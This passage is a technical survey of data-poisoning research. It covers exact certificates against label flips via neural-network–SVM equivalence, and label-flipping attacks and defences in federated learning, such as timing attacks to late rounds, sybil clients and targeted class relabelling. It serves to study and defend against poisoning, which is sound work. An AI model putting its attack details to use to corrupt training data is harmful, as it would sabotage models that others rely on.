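Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, trained a network on the SVM's own objective, with a hinge loss multiplied by $C$ and a penalty on the weights of the last layer. In the infinite-width limit the scores obey

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-f(x)+C\sum_{i:\,y_if(x_i)<1}y_i\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

The penalty pulls every score towards zero. Each example that violates the margin pushes the scores of similar inputs towards its own label. An SVM with kernel $\Theta$ and no offset $b$ follows the same equation when trained by gradient descent, so a network and an SVM that start with the same scores end with the same classifier.

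Other losses lead to other kernel methods:

| Loss | Penalty on last layer | Equivalent kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Yes | SVM |
| Squared | No | Kernel regression |
| Squared | Yes | Kernel ridge regression |
| Logistic | Yes | Regularised kernel logistic regression |

The exact certificates described below apply to the hinge and squared losses. They don't cover the logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss that most deep networks use, because its solution is not linear in the labels and its optimality conditions contain exponentials.

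As a check, Chen and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 10,000 units per layer on 128 images of the digits 0 and 1. Its scores closely followed the SVM's throughout training, and wider networks matched the SVM better than narrower ones.

### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

LabelCert, the method in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, finds the worst possible set of flips for such an SVM. It replaces the training step in the attacker's two-level problem with the conditions that identify an SVM trained on the labels $z$. With $m_i=z_i\sum_jz_j\alpha_j\,\Theta(x_i,x_j)$ for the margin of example $i$, the weights $\alpha$ are optimal exactly when every example satisfies one of these:

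- $\alpha_i=0$ and $m_i\ge1$
- $0<\alpha_i<C$ and $m_i=1$
- $\alpha_i=C$ and $m_i\le1$

The attack alfa-cr differentiates conditions like these to find the effect of a tiny change in a label. LabelCert keeps them as constraints, so it handles full label flips without approximation.

Standard solvers need linear constraints, but these conditions multiply labels by weights. Because $z_i$ can only be $-1$ or $+1$ and $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$, four linear inequalities fix the product $p_i=z_i\alpha_i$ exactly:

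$$-\alpha_i\le p_i\le\alpha_i,\qquad\alpha_i-C(1-z_i)\le p_i\le C(1+z_i)-\alpha_i.$$

For $z_i=1$, the first pair requires $p_i\le\alpha_i$ and the second requires $p_i\ge\alpha_i$, so $p_i=\alpha_i$. For $z_i=-1$, the constraints leave only $p_i=-\alpha_i$. The same technique handles the products of a label and another example's $p_j$. Two binary variables per example select which of the three conditions applies.

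The result is a mixed-integer linear programme with three binary variables for each training label. The solver looks for the labelling within the flip budget that pushes the test input's score furthest towards the other class. If the score still keeps its sign, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the solution is a successful attack, so a prediction goes uncertified only when an attack within the budget can change it.

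A collective version searches for one set of label flips that changes as many test predictions as possible, so it is closer to an indiscriminate attack. It needs an additional binary variable for each test input.

### What LabelCert found on graphs

Solving these programmes can take exponential time in the number of labels, so the experiments used graph neural networks, because graph datasets often have very few labels. These networks classify each node of a graph, such as a paper linked to others by citations, from its own features and those of its neighbours.

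One dataset consisted of the two largest classes in the Cora-ML citation graph, with 1,245 papers and 20 training labels. With one flip, or 5% of the training labels, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a plain network that ignores the links. With four flips, LabelCert could not certify any individual prediction for any of the networks.

The collective results were much better. The next table gives the percentage of 50 test predictions that remain unchanged under the worst single attack. GCN is a graph convolutional network, and SGC is a version of it without the non-linear activation:

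| Flips out of 20 | GCN | SGC | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 17.2 |

With four flips, an attacker can change any one prediction but can't change all of them with the same four. Going from three flips to six gains the attacker very little. Similar plateaus appeared on other datasets, and the paper leaves their cause open. One possible explanation is that a few flips can push nearly every node into one class, which changes about half of the predictions. Changing the rest would mean reversing the classifier, which takes many more flips.

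SGC ranked at least as high as GCN on every dataset, so the non-linear activation did not improve worst-case robustness. The rest of the ranking depended on the dataset. Using more information from the graph helped against small and medium budgets but could hurt against large ones, as in the last row of the table. In networks with skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, extra depth either made little difference or reduced robustness.

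Robustness was much worse with six classes. On the Citeseer citation graph, with 120 labels, one flip reduced GCN's certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips reduced it to zero. All these figures are for infinitely wide networks, and nobody trained finite versions to test the attacks on them.

Certifying one prediction took seconds to minutes on the two-class citation graphs. The collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average for the Cora-ML data and up to three days in rare cases. Running time depends on $C$ as well as the number of labels. The exact certificate finished on Citeseer but was impractical on the full seven-class Cora-ML, which had only 70 labels, because cross-validation had chosen larger values of $C$ there. A relaxed version that treats each class separately took about 20 minutes per node on Cora-ML. On Citeseer, its certified accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage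 points below the exact value.

### When every training example has the same weight

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* gives a few hundred labels as LabelCert's practical limit. The paper's own method, ScaLabelCert, avoids LabelCert's integer programme by setting $C$ so small that training no longer depends on the labels.

The proof needs only the slope of the SVM's dual objective. For the weight $\alpha_i$, the slope is

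$$\sum_jy_iy_j\alpha_j\,\Theta(x_i,x_j)-1\ \le\ C\sum_j|\Theta(x_i,x_j)|-1,$$

because no weight can exceed $C$. Suppose that for every training example,

$$\sum_j|\Theta(x_i,x_j)|\le\frac1C.$$

The slope is then never positive, so increasing a weight never makes the objective worse, and every weight can rise to its maximum, $\alpha_i=C$, whatever the labels are. During training, the scores stay too small for any example to get beyond the margin, so all examples keep contributing with equal weight. For a kernel whose values never exceed 1 in absolute value, $C=1/n$ is always small enough.

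Since all the weights are equal, the prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_iz_i\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

The classifier adds up the test input's similarity to the training examples with each label, then predicts the label with the highest total. The 2011 kernel correction produces the same kind of classifier at its extreme setting, $m=0.5$.

Let $a_i$ be the contribution of example $i$, positive if it supports the current prediction. Flipping its label replaces $a_i$ with $-a_i$ and lowers the total by $2a_i$. The prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than half the original total, so the attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the largest $a_i$.

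For instance, suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 2 and $-1$, which add up to 10. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to $-4$. Changing the prediction takes two flips, so the certified radius is 1. The example with $-1$ already counts against the prediction, so flipping its label would only help the defender.

The first section's five examples on a line, at $-2$, $-2$, 1, 2 and 2, show how stable this classifier can be. With a linear kernel, the condition requires $C\le1/18$. For any positive test input, the contributions are in the ratio $2:2:1:2:2$, so an attacker needs three flips to change the prediction. Flipping the label at $x=1$, which moved the ordinary SVM's boundary by two units at $C=2$, now changes no predictions. But this SVM has no offset, so its boundary stays at zero even if another position would fit the data better.

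With more than two classes, each class's score is the total similarity of the examples that carry its label. Changing an example's label from the leading class to a rival narrows the gap between their scores by twice the example's similarity. If the label came from a third class, the gap narrows by the similarity once. ScaLabelCert sorts these reductions for each rival and picks the rival that needs the fewest flips. It doesn't have to prevent another class from overtaking the leading class first, because that would also change the prediction.

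The slowest step is sorting one list per rival, so the method can handle all 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, but it works for only one test input at a time. The earlier hardness proof used this kind of SVM with only two test inputs, so a fast exact method for collective certificates is unlikely to exist in general.

Kernel regression can be certified the same way without any restriction on $C$. Its score is also a weighted sum of the labels, with weights

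$$(\Theta_{\text{train}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Theta_x,$$

where $\Theta_{\text{train}}$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training examples, $\Theta_x$ holds those between the test input and each training example, and $\lambda$ sets the regularisation. Like the least-squares weights that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for smoothing, these depend only on the inputs. But the matrix has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10, so the experiments with kernel regression used either parts of a dataset or the smaller set of digits 1 and 7.

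### Pricing each vote

EnsembleCert, from the same paper as ScaLabelCert, calculates how many flips it would take to make the classifier for each part of the data vote for each class. This count replaces SS-DPA's assumption that one flip can change any classifier's vote.

Suppose five classifiers vote on two classes, and A beats B by four votes to one. To make B win, an attacker has to change two of the votes for A. SS-DPA's bound counts one flip per vote, so the certified radius is 1. If the four classifiers that voted for A would need 30, 45, 60 and 80 flips to change their votes, the smallest successful attack takes 75 flips and the radius is 74.

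With more classes, the attacker can also close the gap one vote at a time, by moving a vote from the leader to some other class or from a third class to the rival. Finding the combination that needs the fewest label flips is a version of the knapsack problem, and because each part offers few options, the time needed grows only with the square of the number of parts. When there are many classes, it is hard to compute exactly how many flips are needed to move a part's vote to a particular class. EnsembleCert therefore uses a lower bound, which keeps the certificate valid. In the paper's experiments, this bound was nearly the same as the upper bound.

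On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took between about 5 seconds with 50 parts and just under 2 minutes with 500.

### Few parts or many

The experiments measured the median certified radius among correctly classified test images. With kernel regression at $\lambda=100$ on CIFAR-10, the median was 219 flips when the data was split into 10 parts and 173 when it was split into 1,000. On MNIST with $\lambda=0.1$, it was 356 flips for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200. The larger number of parts reduced the median radius in both cases, although SS-DPA had relied on splitting the data into many parts.

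The effect of dividing the data depends on the regularisation. At $\lambda=0.01$ on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. A weakly regularised classifier can change its vote after very few flips, which is close to what SS-DPA assumes, so dividing the data helps. The trend reversed somewhere between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=5$.

The comparison also keeps the type of classifier fixed. Levine and Feizi's own ensemble of 1,000 classifiers had a certified accuracy of 50% at 392 flips on CIFAR-10, well above 219, even though their measure is stricter because it counts misclassified images as failures. Their figure for MNIST with 1,200 parts was 485 flips, compared with 356. So these results show that strongly regularised kernel regression does better with few parts, but not that it beats the best earlier ensembles.

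For the small-$C$ SVM, the number of parts hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 until the parts became so small that a single flip could change a vote. A single model trained on all the data did better than an ensemble. A rough calculation suggests why. If changing a prediction of the single model takes $F$ flips, each of $k$ similar parts needs about $F/k$. An attacker facing a unanimous vote between two classes has to change about half of the parts, which takes

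$$\frac k2\times\frac Fk=\frac F2$$

flips, whatever $k$ is. Dividing the data lets the attacker win half of the parts narrowly and ignore the rest.

The single SVM had non-trivial certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, which is twice the maximum that SS-DPA can certify with 1,000 classifiers. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at a number of flips where the best ensemble's was zero.

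### How much of this concerns deep networks

The CIFAR-10 results come from an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, applied to the same SimCLR features that SS-DPA used. Without an activation, the network's NTK is just a multiple of the inner product $x^\top x'$, plus a constant if the layers have offsets. The certified classifier is therefore a linear SVM or linear regression on fixed features, much like those in the earlier certified defences. The MNIST network had a convolutional layer, but it also used features learned without labels.

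The small-$C$ condition could also reduce accuracy, as the kernel correction can at its extreme setting. When similarities are positive, an SVM that weights all examples equally favours the class with more examples. In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, accuracy was flat across the values of $C$ that were small enough to meet the condition, and the paper describes it as competitive with the accuracy at larger values. CIFAR-10's equal class sizes and very good features probably help. On MNIST, the condition allowed values of $C$ in the hundreds, so it was hardly a restriction.

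A real network has finite width, so its scores differ from those of the SVM. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* gives the difference as at most of order

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}$$

for a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The expression is 0.22 for 1,000 units, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million, so the difference shrinks slowly. Those values still need multiplying by a constant that nobody has computed. Without it, a defender can't tell how wide a network has to be before the certificate covers it, or how large a score has to be to survive the difference.

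The constant may well be huge. In Chen and colleagues' bound, it grows exponentially with the size of the kernel matrix and also depends on how far the parameters move and how many layers the network has. The bound also assumes a smooth loss, and the hinge loss isn't smooth. They separately prove that a finite network trained on the hinge loss converges as fast as an SVM if the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix is at least $2/C$. Under ScaLabelCert's condition, every eigenvalue is at most $1/C$, so the two results can't apply together. The infinite-width equivalence doesn't need the lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, but it's unclear how well finite networks follow that equivalence when $C$ is very small.

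### Bounding the parameters of finite networks

Another kind of certificate follows the training of a finite network step by step. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep an interval for every parameter that contains all the values an attacker within the budget could produce. Each training step works as follows:

1. Bound the network's outputs over all parameter values in the current intervals.
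2. Work backwards through the layers to bound the gradient for each example.
3. Combine these bounds, allowing for the examples the attacker may have changed, and widen the intervals to include every possible update.

If a parameter is between 0.9 and 1.1 and its gradient is between $-0.2$ and 0.3, a step with learning rate 0.1 puts the parameter between 0.87 and 1.12. After the last step, a prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of its class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

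This method does not require infinite width, convexity or a special value of $C$, and its guarantee holds for the network that the defender actually trains. But the intervals are computed as if one attack could cause the worst case for every parameter at once. This makes them too wide, and the excess accumulates with each training step. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the bounds can become useless within a few training iterations, especially with many classes, and earlier experiments with the method had covered only small networks.

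That paper compared the method with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using the same SimCLR features. The finite-width model was a single linear layer trained for two epochs. ScaLabelCert certified more predictions at every setting of gradient clipping, which limits how far one example can move the parameters in a step. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods certified different models. It doesn't test the main advantage of parameter bounds, that they also work for non-linear networks of ordinary width.

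EnsembleCert can also use parameter bounds. For each part, the defender raises the budget until the certificate fails and treats that budget as the number of flips needed to change the part's vote. In an experiment with linear layers on CIFAR-10, this certified considerably more predictions than SS-DPA, which assumes that one flip is enough to change a vote. Repeating the calculation for every budget is slow, so the experiment used only a few parts.

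Widening a network may weaken interval methods even as it improves the SVM approximation. Chen and colleagues saw this in a different problem, certifying predictions against small changes to test images. As they widened a network from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units, the change that interval bounds could certify shrank from 0.0074 to 0.0003. The equivalent SVM certified 0.0081. If training behaves similarly, networks of moderate width could be too narrow for the kernel certificates and too wide for useful parameter bounds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the parameter bounds into a common framework for poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy.

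## Label flipping in federated averaging: what experiments found

Several machines can train a single SVM together while each keeps part of the data. The training problem is still convex, even though the data is not pooled.

### SVMs trained across several nodes

Weerasinghe and colleagues studied a distributed SVM that uses a training method by Alpcan and Bauckhage. Each node holds part of the training set and chooses the dual weights $\alpha_i$ of its own examples. The constraint $\sum_i y_i\alpha_i=0$ links the weights on all nodes, so the method replaces it with a penalty. A node needs the other nodes' support vectors to score its own examples, so a fusion centre collects the support vectors and distributes them in every iteration.

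A flipped example deep inside the other class normally becomes a support vector, so the node holding it sends it to the fusion centre with its false label. The label affects every node, but the fusion centre can inspect it. False labels also affect every client in FedAvg, where the server can't inspect them because it never receives them.

Weerasinghe and colleagues propose a defence that replaces the shared limit $C$ with a separate limit, $C\beta_i$, for each example. To set $\beta_i$, the defence uses the kernel to estimate how many dimensions the data have around the example, then compares how likely that estimate is for an honest example and for an attacked one. They considered alfa, alfa-tilt and simpler flips, as well as attacks on inputs, and report that the defence reduced error rates by 10% on average. In a separate comparison, a distributed SVM needed 44% less communication than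 a centralised one and was 3.07% less accurate.

Zhang and Zhu worked on a version closer to FedAvg, in which nodes exchange classifier parameters instead of support vectors and constraints force the nodes to agree. Their defence has each node reject an update if training on new data changes its variables too much. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that this requires clean initial data and doesn't work with RBF kernels. An attacker who flips labels before training starts would already have corrupted the model that later updates have to resemble.

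### One attacker with many clients

In FedAvg, an attacker who can register new clients can increase its share of the average. Fung and colleagues studied this problem in 2018, using an attacker who runs many fake clients, called sybils, with a common goal. If 90 honest clients and 10 sybils have equally large datasets, the sybils contribute 10% of the average without the attacker having to break into anyone's phone. Strictly speaking, the sybils add falsely labelled examples rather than flip existing labels.

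Their defence, FoolsGold, looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Xie, Hu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) that sybils send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones. The server stores past updates, measures the angles between them and reduces the learning rate of clients whose updates point in similar directions. This defence depends on honest clients having different data, because similar data would make their updates look alike too.

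### Relabelling one class

Tolpegin and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of plain label flipping in FedAvg. The server picked 5 of their 50 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. Each selected client trained for one epoch on its random share of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), so all clients' data came from the same distribution. Malicious clients relabelled one class as another, such as dogs as cats.

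The main measure was source-class recall, the share of test images of the attacked class that the model labels correctly. The next table gives the loss in recall, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The second column shows how many of 1,000 source-class images a model trained without an attack assigned to the target class.

| Attack | Confused without attack | 10% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious | 50% malicious |
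|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 200 | 7.9 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Airplane to bird | 16 | 10.2 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Trouser to dress | 18 | 2.3 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 118 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

With 40% malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, and misclassifying all of them lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, so the other classes must have added back about 3 points. Most of that gain probably came from cats, because a network that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for a dog. In runs with the default 10% of malicious clients, recall for cats rose by 3 points, while the combined change for the other eight classes was 0.2 points. A server that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

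With a single malicious client out of 50, the dog-to-cat attack caused no measurable loss.

Relabeling airplanes as birds was often the most damaging attack, although this was the mistake in the table that the network made least often before the attack. Xie and colleagues describe a later attack that picks the target class closest to the source class in the network's features. That attack compares targets for one source class, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues also changed the source class, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding on airplanes. Changing labels in additional classes can also help the attacker. Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024), in *Partner in Crime*, report median relative increases in attack success of 15.3% to 36.9%, depending on the share of malicious clients.

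### The last rounds matter most

Poisoning that stopped at round 75 had almost no effect on the final model. Source-class recall fell while the malicious clients took part and recovered quickly after they stopped, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to converge.

When poisoning started at round 75, recall went up and down with the number of malicious clients in each round. Three or four more of them than in the previous round could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease in their number could raise it by as much. The final model therefore depended heavily on which clients the server picked last:

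| Attack | Recall, malicious client in last round (%) | Recall, only honest clients in last round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| Automobile to truck | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Dog to cat | 57.5 | 73.1 |
| Trouser to dress | 84.3 | 96.3 |
| Coat to shirt | 51.5 | 89.6 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8 | 73.2 |

When 5 of 50 clients are malicious and 5 clients are selected each round, 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client. For dogs, a 42% chance of losing 15.6 points gives an average loss of 6.6 points, close to the measured 6 to 8. Most of the average damage to that class could therefore come from runs with a malicious client in the last round.

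The influence of false labels varies more during FedAvg than during centralised training. Shuffling a pooled dataset spreads the false labels over all the batches, so their share changes little during training. In FedAvg, one malicious client among the five selected for a round supplies a fifth of that round's average and may supply nothing in the next. A server could probably reduce this variation by averaging the models from the last several rounds.

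An attacker may be able to influence when its clients take part. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated greater availability of malicious clients by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to one. If at least 10% of all clients were malicious, the loss in recall could exceed 20 points, averaged over the last 125 rounds. With fewer malicious clients, greater availability made little difference because there weren't enough of them to fill the places.

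### How many clients an attacker can control

A malicious share of 10% to 40% may be unrealistic. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They argue that earlier studies had greatly overstated the threat. They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only poisons data, and at 0.01% for one who also breaks into the training software and sends doctored updates. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, and assume that the service can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. The researchers also argue that someone with access to a double-digit share of clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server too.

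They tested attacks with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round. The attacks were indiscriminate. A basic version of the label flip relabels class $y$ as $C-1-y$, where $C$ is the (even) number of classes. Their improved version also varies the amount of mislabelled data, because more of it makes the client's update larger but easier for a robust aggregator to reject. With plain averaging, the overall accuracies were (in per cent):

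| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Based on these figures, the paper calls plain averaging "highly robust". That is fair for data poisoning, but the 10-point loss to model poisoning on FEMNIST is large. The paper itself calls a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production service. With existing robust aggregators, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

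Two simple measures also worked well. The server can limit how much data each client contributes. This matters because Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a malicious client up to 100 times the average amount of data, and in standard FedAvg a client with that much data counts as much as 100 average ones. The server can also shrink any update longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$. This reduces the influence of a client with a lot of mislabelled data, which tends to send a long update.

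These results seem to conflict with those of Tolpegin and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. In Tolpegin and colleagues' dog-to-cat attack, 10% of clients lowered source-class recall by 7.9 points. If recall for the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who play down the threat, found a larger fall in overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points, with only 0.1% of clients malicious.

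Both studies also found that a small share of malicious clients does little harm. Tolpegin and colleagues found almost no harm when 2% of clients were malicious, which is 20 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. But their malicious clients had no more data than the honest ones and didn't adapt their label flips. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed for larger datasets and adaptive flips, but didn't study attacks on a single class. Neither study measured how much harm 0.1% of clients could do to one class if they had far more data than the others.

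The number of clients also matters. At a malicious share of 0.1%, with 50 clients per round, about one round in 20 includes a malicious client. In a small federation of hospitals or banks, the share is much higher, since one compromised member out of ten is 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning was completely ineffective in such federations, even with plain averaging. Those attacks were again indiscriminate, and every member took part in every round, so the final model didn't depend on which members happened to be selected. The experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues fall between these cases, because they used as few clients as a federation of organisations but selected them at random, as in federations of phones.

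### Looking for flips in the last layer

A server can't check its clients' labels, but false labels leave a pattern in the updates. The pattern is easiest to see in the last layer. Let $h$ be the features that the last layer receives for a training image, and let $p_c$ be the probability the network gives to class $c$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a gradient step on that image changes the weights of class $c$ by

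$$\eta\,(\mathbb{I}[y=c]-p_c)\,h,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a dog a 70% chance of being a dog and a 20% chance of being a cat. With the honest label, the weights for "dog" move by $0.3\,\eta h$ and those for "cat" by $-0.2\,\eta h$. If the label says "cat", they move by $-0.7\,\eta h$ and $0.8\,\eta h$. A client that relabels all its dogs never pushes the weights for "dog" upwards.

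The defence that Tolpegin and colleagues propose looks for this difference:

1. For each client update, subtract the global model's parameters and keep only those that feed the output for the suspected source class.
2. Collect these differences over many rounds and standardise them.
3. Use principal component analysis to reduce each one to the two numbers that preserve most of the variation.
4. Plot the results and look for a separate cluster.

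If the server doesn't know which class the attacker is targeting, it repeats the procedure for each class. In the experiments, malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters when 2% to 20% of clients were malicious, even when the plots combined updates from 190 rounds. The server can then ignore the clients in the suspicious cluster, and the model would probably soon improve, since it recovered after early poisoning. These tests used clients with similar data and an attacker who didn't try to hide.

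LFighter, by Jebreel and colleagues, also examines the updates clients send. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reweighting updates by how far their features deviate from a central point. Both methods require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

### Reported accuracy instead of updates

AntiFLipper itself doesn't inspect updates. Each client tests the current global model on its own labels and reports the accuracy. If honest clients dominate the model, it should do badly on flipped labels. The server then handles the reports as follows:

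1. Compute the average accuracy of all clients it has not excluded.
2. Multiply the square of each client's distance from the average by 0.1. Subtract the result from the client's trust score if its accuracy is below average, and add it otherwise.
3. Rescale the scores so that they add up to 1.
4. From the third round, count how often each client's score is below 0.0005, and exclude the client at the sixth time.
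5. Average the remaining models, weighted by trust.

In an example with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, each client starts with a trust score of 0.01. If the model's predictions match 90% of the honest clients' labels and 10% of the malicious clients' labels, the average accuracy across clients is 58%. A malicious client is then 48 percentage points below average and loses $0.1\times0.48^2=0.023$, more than its entire score.

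Rahman and colleagues tested the method with 40% malicious clients, which swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs. The method identified every malicious client without excluding an honest one, by round 11 on MNIST and round 18 on CIFAR-10. But this attack makes every label on a malicious client wrong, which maximizes the accuracy gap.

A targeted attack would be much harder to detect. In the dog-to-cat attack, the clean network recognised 69% of dogs and called 20% of them cats. Relabelling the dogs would therefore lower a malicious client's reported accuracy by only about 5 points, a gap that ordinary differences between honest clients could easily hide. With 5 malicious clients out of 50, the penalty is about 0.0002 per round, against an initial score of 0.02. If every client reports in every round and the rescaling is ignored, a malicious client's score would take roughly 100 rounds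 to reach the threshold.

The method also assumes that malicious clients can't falsify their reports, even though they control their own data. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest protected hardware or verifiable computation as possible solutions. But the server does little work, taking about 3 milliseconds per round to combine the updates on MNIST, compared with 120 for LFighter and 161 for the principal-component method. These times exclude the clients' testing of the model, which adds about 11% to their computation.

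### Honest clients that look unusual

The last-layer pattern is less distinctive when clients have heterogeneous data. Like a malicious client, an honest client with no photographs of dogs never raises the weights for "dog". Its update still differs from a malicious one because it lowers those weights using the features of other animals, but both updates also differ from those of clients with correctly labelled photographs of dogs.

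Rahman and colleagues compared nine methods on similar data and on data they had divided moderately unevenly. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | MNIST, similar | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.9 | 54.0 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 96.1 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| FoolsGold | 0.4 | 3.6 | 70.1 | 56.0 |
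| Principal components | 97.5 | 96.8 | 70.3 | 53.6 |
| LFighter | 97.5 | 96.8 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1 | 96.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |

These are averages over all rounds, so a method that takes longer to find the malicious clients scores lower even if its final model is just as good. On MNIST, uneven data made little difference to most methods. On CIFAR-10, the principal-component method lost 16.7 points, LFighter 5.4 and AntiFLipper 1.9. The data were only mildly uneven, and Rahman and colleagues say their results don't cover more extreme cases. AntiFLipper could also exclude an honest client whose data are so unusual that the model persistently does badly on them.

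FoolsGold's 0.4% accuracy on MNIST is far worse than guessing, which would give about 10%. A network trained only on the swapped labels would get almost everything wrong, so FoolsGold probably gave nearly all the weight to the malicious clients. Rahman and colleagues attribute its failure to heterogeneous data, but it did even worse when clients had similar data. That result fits FoolsGold's design better than their explanation does, since FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that send similar updates, and honest clients with similar data send similar updates.

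Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tested stronger heterogeneity. They trained a small network on MNIST with 20 clients, 5 of which relabelled all their 5s as 8s. In the heterogeneous setting, they split the clients into four groups, and 90% of each client's data came from a few digits that differed between groups. The malicious clients made up one whole group.

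They tried four aggregation rules. Krum picks the update closest to the others, and the median and trimmed mean discard extreme values of each parameter. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one computed by the server from a small clean dataset. The share of each digit that the model recognised was (in per cent):

| Rule | Digit 5, similar data | Digit 5, heterogeneous | Digit 8, heterogeneous | Digit 9, heterogeneous |
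|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 57 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| FLTrust | 53 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

On similar data, all four rules protected the attacked digit, 5, which plain averaging recognised 60% of the time without an attack. On heterogeneous data, none of them did. The attack alone can't explain this, because networks trained with three of the rules also recognised no 9s, which weren't attacked. It is even harder to explain the loss of the 8s, because relabelling 5s as 8s should make the network predict 8 more often.

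Heterogeneous data probably caused much of the damage. If only a quarter of the clients have many 9s, only their updates strongly train the model to recognise that digit, and a rule that discards unusual values may discard those updates. The experiment didn't include a run with heterogeneous data but without an attack, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from flipped labels.

Li and colleagues propose judging clients by their accuracy on each class. The server tests every client's model on clean data. If $A_{kc}$ is the accuracy of client $k$'s model on class $c$ and $G_c$ is the global model's accuracy on that class, the client's score is

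$$\sum_c A_{kc}\,(1-G_c).$$

A client's score is the sum of its accuracies on each class, each weighted by one minus the global model's accuracy on that class. This gives the most weight to classes on which the global model does badly, since an attacker may have targeted them. Suppose the global model's accuracies on three classes are 0.24, 0.55 and 0.57. A client with accuracies of 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65 scores 1.19, while one with 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97 scores 1.09, although both average about 0.73. The server keeps only the clients with the highest scores.

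This method reached 88.3% overall accuracy on the heterogeneous digits, compared with 65% to 72% for the other four rules. But the server has to be given the number of malicious clients and a clean dataset 5% as large as the training data. For MNIST, that is about 3,000 labelled digits, which might be enough to train a comparable classifier without any clients.

### Flips in federated generative models

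Label flipping can also affect models that generate images. In a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator takes a label and produces an image of that class. Relabelling training images of cats as dogs should make the generator produce something like a cat when asked for a dog.

Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, model the poisoned class as a mixture of the two real classes. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of real images in the target class (dogs) and $P_s$ that of the source class (cats). The generator then learns

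$$(1-\beta)P_t+\beta P_s,\qquad\beta=\frac{\alpha r}{1+\alpha r},$$

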